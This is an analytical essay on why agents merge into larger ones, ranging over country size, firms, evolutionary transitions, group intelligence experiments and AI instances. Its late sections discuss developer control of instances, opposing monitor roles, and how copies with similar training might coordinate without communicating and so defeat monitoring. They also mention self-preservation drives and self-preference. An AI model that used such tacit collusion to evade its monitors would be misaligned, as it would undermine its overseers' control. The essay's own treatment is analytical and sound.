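As N rises, the first part falls because smaller countries suit their citizens better, and the second part rises because there are more governments to pay for. The total is lowest when adding one more country would lower the first part by exactly as much as it raises the second, at N = √(ga/(4k)). If ga is 1,600 and k is 1, the best number of countries is √400 = 20. If each government costs four times as much, the best number is √100 = 10.

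| Countries | Cost of differences | Total cost if k = 1 | Total cost if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 170 |

The model yields one world state only if governments are extremely expensive or people differ very little. Better technology need not produce larger states in the model, because an invention that makes each government cheaper to run favours more countries, while one that helps a government serve distant or dissenting citizens favours fewer. By changing how hard it is to coordinate, AI could likewise favour either larger or smaller groups.

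People may not choose the best number of countries. *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1996) models what happens when people can change borders by majority vote. In the simplest case, the number of countries becomes √(ga/(2k)), which is about 28 in the first example instead of 20. Spolaore explains that people far from the centre pay the same taxes as everyone else for a government that suits them less. Paying them to stay could prevent inefficient secessions, but such payments have been rare.

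War, by contrast, favours larger countries, because their citizens pay less per head for defence and are less likely to come into conflict with foreigners. The version with war replaces ga with ga − pe, where p is the chance of conflict when two foreigners meet and e measures what is at stake. If pe is 800, the number of countries chosen by vote falls from 28 to 20. Peace should therefore lead countries to break up, which fits the end of the Cold War. But the paper appeared after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it explained a known event rather than forecasting it. Votes on borders have also been rare, and rulers have drawn many borders by force.

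Trade grew both when the number of countries was falling before 1914 and when it was rising after 1950. Gancia and colleagues explain this by separating two jobs of government. Localities want the same commercial rules as their trading partners, but their own laws on matters such as language, schooling and welfare. When trade first grows, localities get common rules most efficiently by forming larger countries. As trade grows further, countries become so large and varied that a second layer of government is worth the expense. The localities then form small countries within a large economic union.

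The European Union resembles this outcome, and Britain's departure in 2020 showed that a member can leave. If the theory is right, closer integration can reduce the need for full mergers, because states can share control over some decisions and keep control of the rest.

### Why there is more than one firm

Ronald Coase asked a similar question in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937): if markets coordinate people so well, why do firms exist? He answered that using a market is costly. A carmaker that hired a different contractor for every task would have to find each one, compare prices and negotiate. It can avoid much of this by employing people who agree, within limits, to do as they are told.

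Managing people is costly too, and the cost rises as a firm grows, because managers who oversee more activities make more mistakes and lose track of where staff and equipment would be most useful. A firm should therefore expand until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else. Coase noted that the telephone could make firms larger or smaller, because it makes both distant branches and outside suppliers easier to deal with. Firms grow if an invention lowers the cost of managing more than the cost of using the market, and shrink if it lowers the cost of using the market more.

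In the United States, the largest firms have grown relative to the rest. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), found that the top 1% of corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in the 2010s. Employment is much less concentrated. Firms with fewer than 500 workers still employ nearly half of the private workforce, and Walmart, the largest private employer, employs about 1% of American workers.

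Takeovers are among the clearest mergers of agents in human society, because the acquired company's board gives up control and the company's old goals may disappear. But its employees keep their own aims and can resign. Companies also regularly sell off divisions that would do better alone.

### A stalled transition

Some biologists think humans are partway through a transition in individuality, in which societies would become the units that evolve. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns raised the possibility in *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition from Individual to Group?* (2007). The transition would be stalled in the sense that people cooperate with strangers on a huge scale but still have interests that conflict with those of their group.

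In *Long-Term Gene–Culture Coevolution and the Human Evolutionary Transition* (2021), Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that the transition is still under way because culture now solves problems faster than genes can, mainly through organised groups. For example, the survival of a baby who would have died without a surgeon depends less on its parents' genes than on a society that can train surgeons and run hospitals. Waring and Wood expect the group to replace the individual as the main unit of adaptation if people's success depends more and more on what their group has learned.

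People have clearly become more dependent on groups, which is part of a transition to a larger agent. Few people in rich countries could feed themselves alone. But culture doesn't stay inside one group as genes stay inside a body. Japan copied many Western institutions in the late nineteenth century, but this didn't make it the offspring of any Western state. An institution can therefore spread widely while the society that invented it declines, which weakens the case for treating societies as the units that reproduce.

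Human societies also fail both of West and colleagues' conditions for a completed transition. States have no equivalent of a queen who breeds for sterile workers. Even under China's one-child policy, couples still had their own children. Citizens also have goals that conflict with the state's, which is why states need tax inspectors and punish deserters.

Whether people can leave their society is harder to judge. About 300 million people live outside the country where they were born, so some people can move to another society, which a liver cell can't do. Many others can't afford to move or can't get permission. States have claimed almost all habitable land, so even people who can choose which state to live under have almost nowhere to live without one, like the defeated villagers in Peru's valleys.

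## Whether smarter individuals form more unified groups

Humans are the most intelligent animals and also form by far the largest societies of unrelated individuals, so the two may be connected. Intelligence may help people live together, or living together may have made them intelligent. Only the first possibility would support the claim that intelligence causes merging.

### A social history of intelligence

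Evans and colleagues argue for the second. On their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, rather than as their habitats became harsher. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to work it all out again. Writing, law and bureaucracy put some of that knowledge into institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy, and write that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They see language models, which learn from the written record of all this, as continuing the sequence. They also point to debate-like reasoning inside AI models, and conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for AI agents, such as equivalents of courts and markets, as into the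 agents themselves.

Evans and colleagues hold that no earlier leap in intelligence was an upgrade to individual brains, but the first step in their history fits this badly, because the primate evidence they cite is that animals in larger groups have larger brains. The scribe is a better example of a group performing well, but it doesn't show that the group had goals of its own, since the accounts could have served only the aims of whoever ruled the city. Evans and colleagues do credit corporations and states with collective agency, but nothing in their history shows that this agency grew because the members became smarter.

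The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, replied in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He argues that groups can also make people more stupid, and that the falling returns to academic research suggest that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with the size of the group. Perhaps collective intelligence and collective stupidity now cancel out. In that case an earlier surplus of collective intelligence produced the knowledge that AI has learned from, but neither people nor AI agents could get much further. Holme claims only that nobody has ruled this out, and the rapid progress of AI agents counts against it. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that AI agents resemble human society today because they learned from it, but commercial pressure could soon make them quite different. Analogies with human groups would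 then be little evidence about AI agents either way.

### Brains and groups

The social brain hypothesis holds that group life drove primate intelligence. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* gives a strict version, in which animals solve a problem in their environment by cooperating in a close-knit group, and need large brains to hold that group together. This version supports the causal claim better than Evans and colleagues' history does, because it makes intelligence a condition for a cohesive group. But the cohesion it describes is far short of individuals merging into one agent. Natural selection favours large brains in this account because individuals in larger groups leave more offspring, and whole groups don't have to compete as units.

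The anthropologist Robin Dunbar supplied the original evidence in the 1990s. In his plots, as described in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, species with larger groups had a larger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain, while the share of fruit in their diet made no difference. His 1992 comparison covered 38 genera. In 2017, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* found the opposite, using a much larger sample and newer family trees. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, and several measures of social life did not predict brain size.

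Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, criticised earlier methods for assuming that brains adapt instantly when a species changes its way of life, and used a model that allows for a delay. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size left unexplained. Leaf eaters had smaller brains, possibly because a gut that can digest leaves takes energy that a large brain would need. Among species that don't live mainly on leaves, a change from solitary males with scattered mates to groups in which both sexes have several mates would roughly triple relative brain size over the 73 million years of the family tree. But doubling group size would reduce relative brain size by 2.7%, an effect that seems to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives.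 The social effect on brain size apparently depends on how complicated an animal's relationships are rather than how many companions it has.

Other animals fit no simple rule. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have some of the largest brains among invertebrates, yet most live alone and some eat each other. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, but no link between brain size and social life. In earlier work they review, birds that live in groups of 5 to 30 seem to have larger brains for their size than solitary birds or those in big flocks, and among whales and dolphins, species that live in medium-sized groups have the largest brains. A recent meta-analysis, which mostly covers mammals and birds, found that more social animals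 tend to have better cognitive abilities.

African mole-rats provide a more direct test, because some species live in colonies where most members do not breed, the closest mammals come to an ant colony. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats* reports that solitary mole-rats have larger brains and more neurons than social ones, although differences in body size complicate the comparison. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, and all these results are correlations. Still, if intelligence led to merging, the most unified groups should have the members with the largest brains, which is not the case in mole-rats or in the simplified castes of social insects.

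### Whether clever members make a clever group

Evans and colleagues also rely on experiments with small groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a single number, the general factor *g*. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. Across two studies, they gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in one study and 44% in the other, much as *g* does for individuals.

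Surprisingly, *c* was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Its correlation with their average score was 0.15, so that score accounted for only about 2% of the variation in *c* between groups. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (r = 0.26) and worse when a few people did most of the talking (r = −0.41). In one study, more intelligent people did better on an architectural design task when they worked alone, but when groups did the same task, their members' average intelligence did not reliably predict the result.

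*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2010 study. Across three studies with 312 people, members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither equal turn-taking nor the number of women helped, although both were associated with higher scores in the 2010 study. After separating groups' general ability from their performance on particular tasks, Bates and Gupta found that individual IQ explained all of the differences in general ability.

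The original team responded with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that the 22 studies were all the team's own, and that most of the studies left out of the analysis reached different conclusions. In their own experiment with 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the results better than one. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) have since reanalysed the data from the same 5,279 people and now favour three components (memory, attention and reasoning) arranged in a hierarchy.

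*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review of the wider literature, gives reason for caution about both sides. It found that every attempt by Woolley's team and its collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. The correlation between *c* and average IQ was 0.32 in the independent studies and 0.10 in the others. On separate tasks, average IQ barely predicted how groups did (0.06), but this figure rests on five samples, and three older meta-analyses put it at about 0.28. The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta used several that closely resemble ordinary IQ tests, on which individual ability should matter most. Members' intelligence therefore probably matters more than the 2010 paper suggested, but how much more depends on the task.

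Neither answer supports the claim that intelligence causes merging. If Woolley and colleagues are right, smarter members add little to a group's ability. If Bates and Gupta are right, smarter members add a great deal, but the group's ability is then just that of its members, and we don't need to posit an additional mind to explain it. None of these researchers tested whether a group had goals of its own.

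### Why adding members stops helping

Holme's doubt about scale has a mathematical basis. In the earlier example of people guessing an ox's weight, the average was accurate because their errors were independent. But people who have read the same books or learned the same method tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging more guesses doesn't remove those errors.

Let s be the typical size of one person's error (the standard deviation), and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. To get the variance of the average of n guesses, add n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each person paired with each other person. Dividing the total by n² gives

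s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

A larger group shrinks only the second part. The table shows the typical error of the average, in kilograms, if each person is typically off by 50 kg.

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 30.0 | 41.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 22.8 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 22.4 | 38.7 |

When r is 0.6, a thousand people together are only slightly more accurate than five, and less accurate than two people whose errors are independent. One person with a typical error of 38 kg would be more accurate than the thousand together.

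Smarter members can even make the group's estimate worse. Suppose five people whose errors correlate at r = 0.2 take the same course. It cuts each person's typical error from 50 kg to 40 kg, but it also teaches them all the same habits, which raises r to 0.8. The typical error of their average then rises from 30 kg to about 37 kg.

Experiments on group size give mixed results. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists a 1924 study in which larger groups gave better average estimates of an object's weight, and a 1952 study in which groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions but groups of four did no better than pairs. The formula covers only averages, but people who talk can also correct each other. In a 1932 experiment on reasoning problems, the suggestions that groups of four rejected were usually wrong, and someone other than the proposer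 had usually spotted the mistake. This kind of correction works only if the person checking doesn't share the error, which is a reason to expect less from a thousand copies of one AI model than from a thousand different experts.

### Cooperation under temptation

The most direct evidence on whether intelligence brings people together comes from experiments in which they could gain by cheating. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 792 people, mostly students, for a series of games. In the main treatment, participants first took a test of abstract reasoning. Two days later they returned for one of two kinds of session, one for higher scorers and one for lower scorers, without being told how the researchers had sorted them. They then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with these payoffs:

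| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

After each round, a pair had a 75% chance of playing another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Players then got a new partner and kept playing matches for 45 minutes.

Both kinds of session began with similar rates of cooperation. The higher scorers' rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the lower scorers' stayed at about 40%. The main difference was that lower scorers more often defected just after both partners had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but put 23 points at risk in every later round. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. Higher scorers were no more forgiving of defection, and if anything they punished it more often.

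Several results count against the idea that intelligent people are simply nicer. Higher and lower scorers gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it felt right. Both groups soon learned to coordinate in a game that offered no gain from breaking an agreement. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low among higher scorers too, except in one session.

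The payoffs suggest that intelligent players cooperated when it was likely to earn them more and stopped when it wasn't. Suppose every partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects. With four rounds on average, the second strategy earns more if at least 16% of partners use it. With two rounds, the figure rises to 38%, because there is less time to make up the loss from cooperating with a defector.

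Mixing higher and lower scorers did not lead to exploitation. In mixed sessions, higher scorers cooperated more, but earnings converged over time. Cooperation was about 14% lower in sessions with only lower scorers than in mixed sessions, but it did not differ significantly between mixed sessions and those with only higher scorers. The higher scorers may have taught the others by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection.

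This depended on players not knowing whom they faced. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation fell because more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and the difference in payoffs is small, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

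Greater intelligence can therefore bring more cooperation, but even the players who cooperated nine times out of ten remained separate agents. Each kept a separate score, watched for betrayal and was free to defect in the next round. The experiments gave them no way to merge. A test of merging would let two players hand all their later choices to a joint agent that maximised their combined score, and let either take back control when leaving would raise their own score. If intelligence leads to merging, more intelligent players should join more often and stay even when they could gain by leaving.

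## Which obstacles to merging AI lacks, and which remain

The players in the cooperation experiments could not copy themselves, inspect each other's thinking or hand their choices to a joint agent. Software can easily copy itself and may be able to do the other two, so AI systems could merge further than we would expect from the human record. That depends on whether they share goals, communicate easily, suppress conflict, succeed or fail together, and compete as whole groups.

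### Copies as a superorganism

An early argument that AI would meet these conditions concerned emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expected competition to favour superorganisms, meaning groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

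Emulations that accept deletion would be useful because people's productivity varies so much with tiredness and boredom. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the most successful. A self-interested emulation would try to escape such treatment, but a member of a superorganism would accept it.

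The same method would keep values constant. Copies start with the same loyalties, but experience may change those loyalties, so the superorganism would regularly replace each copy with a fresh one from the saved state. An animal's body can slow the spread of mutant cells, but it can't return every cell to its original state.

Emulations would also have a reason to make their copies loyal to each other. Suppose an emulation, A, cares only about copies made from itself and is about to create two, B and C. Because A cares equally about both, it does best if they also care equally about each other, so it has reason to train them that way. In one model of insect colonies, mothers similarly start by manipulating their offspring into helping.

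Shulman expected superorganisms to outcompete ordinary emulations in the market. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, owners will make more copies, until wages fall to that cost. Suppose hardware then rents for 100 a day and an ordinary emulation earns 100. A superorganism whose members each earn 110 can offer 105 for the same hardware and still make a profit, while an ordinary emulation would lose money at that price.

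Developers already treat language models in some of these ways. They start instances for a single task, end them when the task is done, and start each new one from the same frozen weights. But Shulman's superorganism would grow by copying itself and displacing its rivals, so separate agents would not have to merge. It is more like a cluster of yeast whose daughter cells stay attached than a group formed when unrelated individuals join.

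### A firm without conflicting interests

The cryptographer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies similar reasoning to companies. Large producers have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but Coase explained that firms stop growing when it costs too much to manage more people. Dai attributes much of that cost to people wanting different things, so that owners have to monitor managers, and managers have to monitor staff. If every worker were a copy of one AI that served the chief executive's wishes, these costs would almost disappear. Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of a single AI should not run the whole economy.

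How large such a firm would grow depends on what other costs remain. Suppose each new worker adds 10 units of output, but coordinating with each existing colleague uses up 0.1 units. The firm stops hiring at about 100 workers, when coordinating with the next one would use up all the output they add. If four-fifths of the coordination loss comes from conflicting interests, and using copies removes that part, the loss per colleague falls to 0.02 units and the firm grows to about 500 workers, still far smaller than a whole economy.

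The remaining fifth stands for problems that shared goals don't solve, such as duplicated work and lost information. Anthropic's first attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem with a team of agents failed because of problems like these, even though all the agents had the same assignment.

Dai's workers don't need any goals beyond serving the executive. A company staffed by them might be a very capable agent, but it would have replaced its employees rather than merging with them.

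### Minds without skulls

Millidge goes further and expects minds themselves to merge. In a December 2025 keynote, he argued that ancient empires could use troops from conquered land to conquer more, but none grew to rule the world because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might overthrow him and tax collectors who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. AI systems might also share their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words, and check each other for signs of deception. Millidge compares the result to the origin of multicellular life, with whole minds in place of cells.

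In 2026 Millidge added an explanation of why minds are separate. Human brains exchange information slowly, mostly through speech. Our distant ancestors had no libraries or markets, so each brain had to contain every mental ability that survival required. Millidge calls such a self-sufficient mind "autarkic", a word economists use for countries that don't trade. Countries that can trade cheaply tend to specialise, and he expects the same of minds. An AI that can instantly borrow another's skill doesn't need to keep that skill itself.

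He also expects less and less thinking to start from scratch. He pictures a civilisation's knowledge as a sphere, with unsolved problems at its surface. If the radius doubles, the surface grows fourfold and the volume eightfold, so there is twice as much settled knowledge for each unit of surface. Most minds would then spend their time finding and adapting existing answers, and few would need the general ability to choose goals and pursue them in unfamiliar circumstances. A larger mind would have that ability instead and would give its parts their skills and objectives, much as an animal finds its own food while its liver cells have lost the ability to live alone.

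This forecast supports merging more than blending. Millidge expects the larger mind to be able to rewrite its parts' goals, and if it can, there is little doubt that the larger mind is the one acting. He does think individuality comes in degrees, and he suggests measuring it by how much information in a mind an observer could not work out from its surroundings.

### Whether competition leaves one mind

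Millidge uses a simple model to ask whether competition would eliminate all but one kind of mind. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and let S(π) be how well selection rewards it. After selection, each policy's share of the population is

p(π) = exp(βS(π)) / Z

where β is the strength of selection and Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose there are three policies, of which A and B score 1 and C scores 0.9.

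| Strength of selection (β) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 50 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% |

Strong selection eliminates C but doesn't favour A over B, so differences that don't affect the score can last indefinitely. Weaker selection also allows policies that are nearly as good as the best to survive. Near a smooth peak, a policy can differ from the best one by an amount proportional to √(ε/λ) while scoring no more than ε below it, where λ measures how sharply the score curves downwards in that direction. If λ is a hundred times smaller, policies can differ ten times as much.

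The model shows how similar the survivors will be, but not whether they will form one agent. A million copies of policy A could still compete with each other for hardware.

In real competition, scores also depend on what everyone else is doing. This frequency-dependent selection can preserve a mixture of types, and Millidge points out that stronger selection then makes the mixture more stable. He thinks a single type could still win in one case, if a more intelligent agent could carry out every strategy open to a less intelligent one, plus others. Intelligence would then be an advantage whatever the rest of the population did. But this requires that extra intelligence take few extra resources and that a general mind match every specialist. Position also matters, since someone who could imitate a president perfectly would still lack the president's authority.

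Even then, separate minds might be better at some things than one large mind. Millidge calls this difference the "internalization gap". For example, ten independent laboratories might try approaches that a single director would never fund. If a larger mind could get the same variety by creating ten sub-minds, the gap would be zero and staying separate would have no lasting advantage.

Millidge says a large gap is one of several factors that could stop the process. Merging might have drawbacks, or weaker agents might form a coalition against a leader before it became unbeatable. If competition is mild enough, people could also build AIs that value individuality, and those AIs could survive even if they were less efficient. Distance also limits merging, because light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star system, so a mind there would have to act largely alone. Light crosses a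 sphere as wide as Earth's orbit in about 17 minutes, and Millidge doubts that delays within the solar system would be enough to prevent merging, because empires in the age of sail held together with delays of months. In the keynote, Millidge also suggested that minds might join and separate repeatedly, as slime moulds do.

Experience with AI so far gives Millidge's account mixed support. He used to expect specialised systems to win, but he acknowledges that general ones have become more dominant, which he takes as a sign that there are few barriers to a single mind. This trend also counts against his explanation of why minds bundle their skills, since language models aren't confined to a skull and the best of them still do almost everything. A comment on Millidge's keynote suggests the reason is economic, since one large model outperforms many specialised ones trained for the same cost.

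### Same weights, different interests

Clones in nature cooperate because natural selection favors genes that help their own copies, whichever body those copies are in. Two AI instances with the same weights don't automatically share an interest in this way, because their goals depend on their training and instructions. If both are trying to get a theorem proved, each can leave the proof to the other. But their goals conflict if one is trying to buy a car for its user at the lowest possible price and the other is trying to sell that car at the highest.

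*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* similarly distinguishes sharing weights, sharing memory and sharing reward. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward, a model's actions within one attempt at a task usually share a reward, while its actions in different attempts do not. A developer could have one model play the red, blue and green players in a game, each with its own objective. Training can therefore give copies of a model common or opposed interests.

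The economist Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would last even among copies that start with them. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that values are well aligned within a single brain or a small team, but much less so within a species or a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and a mind's values may be too entangled with the rest of it to hold fixed easily. Resetting every copy to one saved state prevents this drift but makes it harder to innovate. If one copy has adapted to tax law and another to surgery, there may be no easy way to combine them, and a copy adequate at both may be worse at each than the specialist. This objection applies only partly to language models, because instances can write down what they learn for others to read, as the thousand provers did.

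*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how models treat a similar player when each has its own score. Nine language models, none of them among today's strongest, played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions did not mention similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

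The payoffs in Proto and colleagues' experiment show why similarity can matter. Suppose the other player will make the same choice as you with probability b, and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 48b + 12(1 − b) on average, while defecting earns 25, so cooperating is better if b is above 13/36 (about 36%). But a player who regards the other's choice as independent of its own will defect whatever b is, because defecting earns more against either choice.

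In their written reasoning, the models were mostly self-interested and rarely considered the two players' joint welfare. But as the stated similarity rose, they stopped treating the other player as independent and began treating it as a predictable part of their own decision. This is closer to blended agency than anything in the human experiments. The effect was fragile, though. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

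Kundu and colleagues also prove that exact copies that reason in this way will reach the best outcome available to players who all act alike. The guarantee is weaker for near-copies, especially in large groups. If every pair is 99% similar, each agent could lose up to 1% of the range of possible payoffs in a group of two, 9% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred, though in some games they lose nothing.

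Some evidence suggests that intelligence encourages this kind of cooperation. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more in favour of treating their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. But the players still have separate scores, and the argument gives them no reason to cooperate with agents unlike themselves.

### Cheap communication helps traders too

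Fast communication between AI systems would make it easier both to control a sub-agent and to hire an independent one, like the telephone in Coase's account. Millidge accepts that either effect could outweigh the other. He also argues that the difference between the two arrangements would eventually stop mattering, because an economy of countless firms trading without friction would behave like one giant firm.

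That argument is mistaken because agents can cooperate without becoming a single agent. Firms that trade without friction still have separate goals, and each would abandon an arrangement that no longer served it. An observer would still need to know each firm's goals to predict when the arrangement would end.

Agents can also read each other's minds without merging. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that read each other's source code before playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Another, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots can cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. They don't need to check whether they are copies, and each can keep its own goals.

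Hanson thinks that ordinary property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains that Shulman expects from superorganisms. For instance, an emulation could agree before it is copied that each copy will start with a fixed budget and stop running when the money runs out. Hanson concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers. He expects this to make organisations somewhat larger, but sees no reason for one to grow to the size of a civilisation.

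### Control and shared fate

Developers can suppress conflict among AI instances better than any insect colony or state can among its members. They can read an instance's written reasoning, test thousands of copies in staged situations, and reset or delete any that misbehave. Millidge expects a larger mind to need such defences permanently, because a part that began to pursue its own growth would be a kind of "mind cancer". For now, though, people hold these powers. Honeybee workers that destroy each other's eggs serve their own genetic interests, but deleting an instance serves the developer's interests. This control makes a team of instances more orderly but does not give the team its own goals.

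Developers can also use their control to keep instances from uniting. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler recommends giving AI systems opposing roles, so that some propose plans while others criticise or monitor them. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* gives a reason to doubt that this will work with copies. Kulveit asks readers to make their hands fence with toothpicks. A real fight is hard because whatever controls one hand knows too much about the other. AI systems with similar training might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the other will do. Kundu and colleagues' results suggest that some models can do this, but two of the nine models defected even against a player described as 100% similar.

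All instances of a model stop when its developer retires it, so to that extent they share a fate. But an instance normally ends with its task whether its team succeeds or fails, so its survival doesn't depend on the result. A *Buchnera* bacterium, in contrast, can have descendants only if the aphid it lives in does. Agents that work for rival companies have even less of a shared fate than instances on the same team.

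Few AI instances can leave a team, because someone else controls the machines they run on. But unlike a termite queen, they can still work alone, and an operator can give the next instance of the same model a job of its own.

### A pool of resources or a creature

Groups of cells became individuals partly because whole groups competed and left similar successors. Deployed AI models don't reproduce this way. A developer trains a model, runs as many instances as it needs, and later replaces the model with another.

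Drexler considers this difference fundamental. Training rewards a model for doing its tasks well, not for surviving. People expect intelligence to come with a drive for self-preservation because every earlier intelligence came from organisms that had to survive, but Drexler describes today's AI as "a pool of resources, not a creature". People have sent spacecraft to the Moon by dividing the work into limited tasks with budgets and reviews, though no single person understood the whole project. He thinks even superintelligent systems could work like this.

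The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem fits Drexler's description well, since it had a limited task and stopped when it finished. But Drexler is describing an option more than making a forecast. He accepts that people may build unified agents, and that systems with persistent, unlimited goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. *how and why to read drexler on ai* notes that he says little about when people might still want agents.

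Developers also have reasons to connect the parts of the pool. In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects them to make many copies of a capable AI to get more work from it, and to connect the copies so they can share what they learn. It might then be useful to think of the whole collective as one AI. He points out that the threat to chimpanzees came from what millions of humans could do together, not from any single clever human.

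A looser kind of selection already happens, because companies keep the team designs that work and copy their rivals' designs. But a design can thrive after the group that invented it is gone, as can an institution that spreads between states. Selection would act much more strongly on whole groups of AI instances if the groups earned money, paid for their own computing and used the profits to run more copies of themselves.

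### What counts as one AI

Whether AIs have merged depends on what counts as one AI. Kulveit named his essay *The Pando Problem* after a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the grove can also count as one plant. The essay lists several things that "one AI" could mean, and a team of copies would be described differently under each.

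| One AI could be | What holds it together | A team of copies would then be |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | The context of one conversation or task | Many agents that might merge |
| A set of weights | The same trained network | One agent in many places |
| A model family | A name and character that persist through updates | Part of an agent that outlasts each version |
| A character | A stable personality, which other weights could also support | One agent, if all the copies have the same character |
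| All similar AIs together | Overlapping training data and methods | Part of a loose superorganism |

Most of these boundaries have problems. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that several pieces of hardware may contribute to one conversation, so a mind can't just be one machine. A conversation is also a problematic boundary, since a provider may switch models partway through. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses work by Beckmann and Butlin, who consider whether a persona could mark the boundary, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. They regard the evidence as preliminary.

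The most useful proposal for judging mergers is in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability. To decide whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, it proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Copies that share an aim and a set of notes might then be one agent, while the copies that haggle over a car are two. This method is hard to apply because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so people have to infer them from its behaviour.

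Researchers have also studied where models draw their own boundaries. *This Is So Claude!* describes 2026 experiments based on six accounts of what an AI is: its weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a system that includes its tools and surroundings. The experiments tested whether models could adopt each account and whether doing so changed their behaviour. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, added a logically contradictory version of each account and tested models on sets of six, such as one coherent account with five contradictory ones. It concluded that contradictory identities can also be stable. A model's acceptance of an identity is therefore weak evidence that the identity describes a real boundary.

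Models' preferences can also depend on what people tell them they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told some models that they were a different company's model. The more firmly a model accepted the false identity of Claude, the more it favoured Claude.

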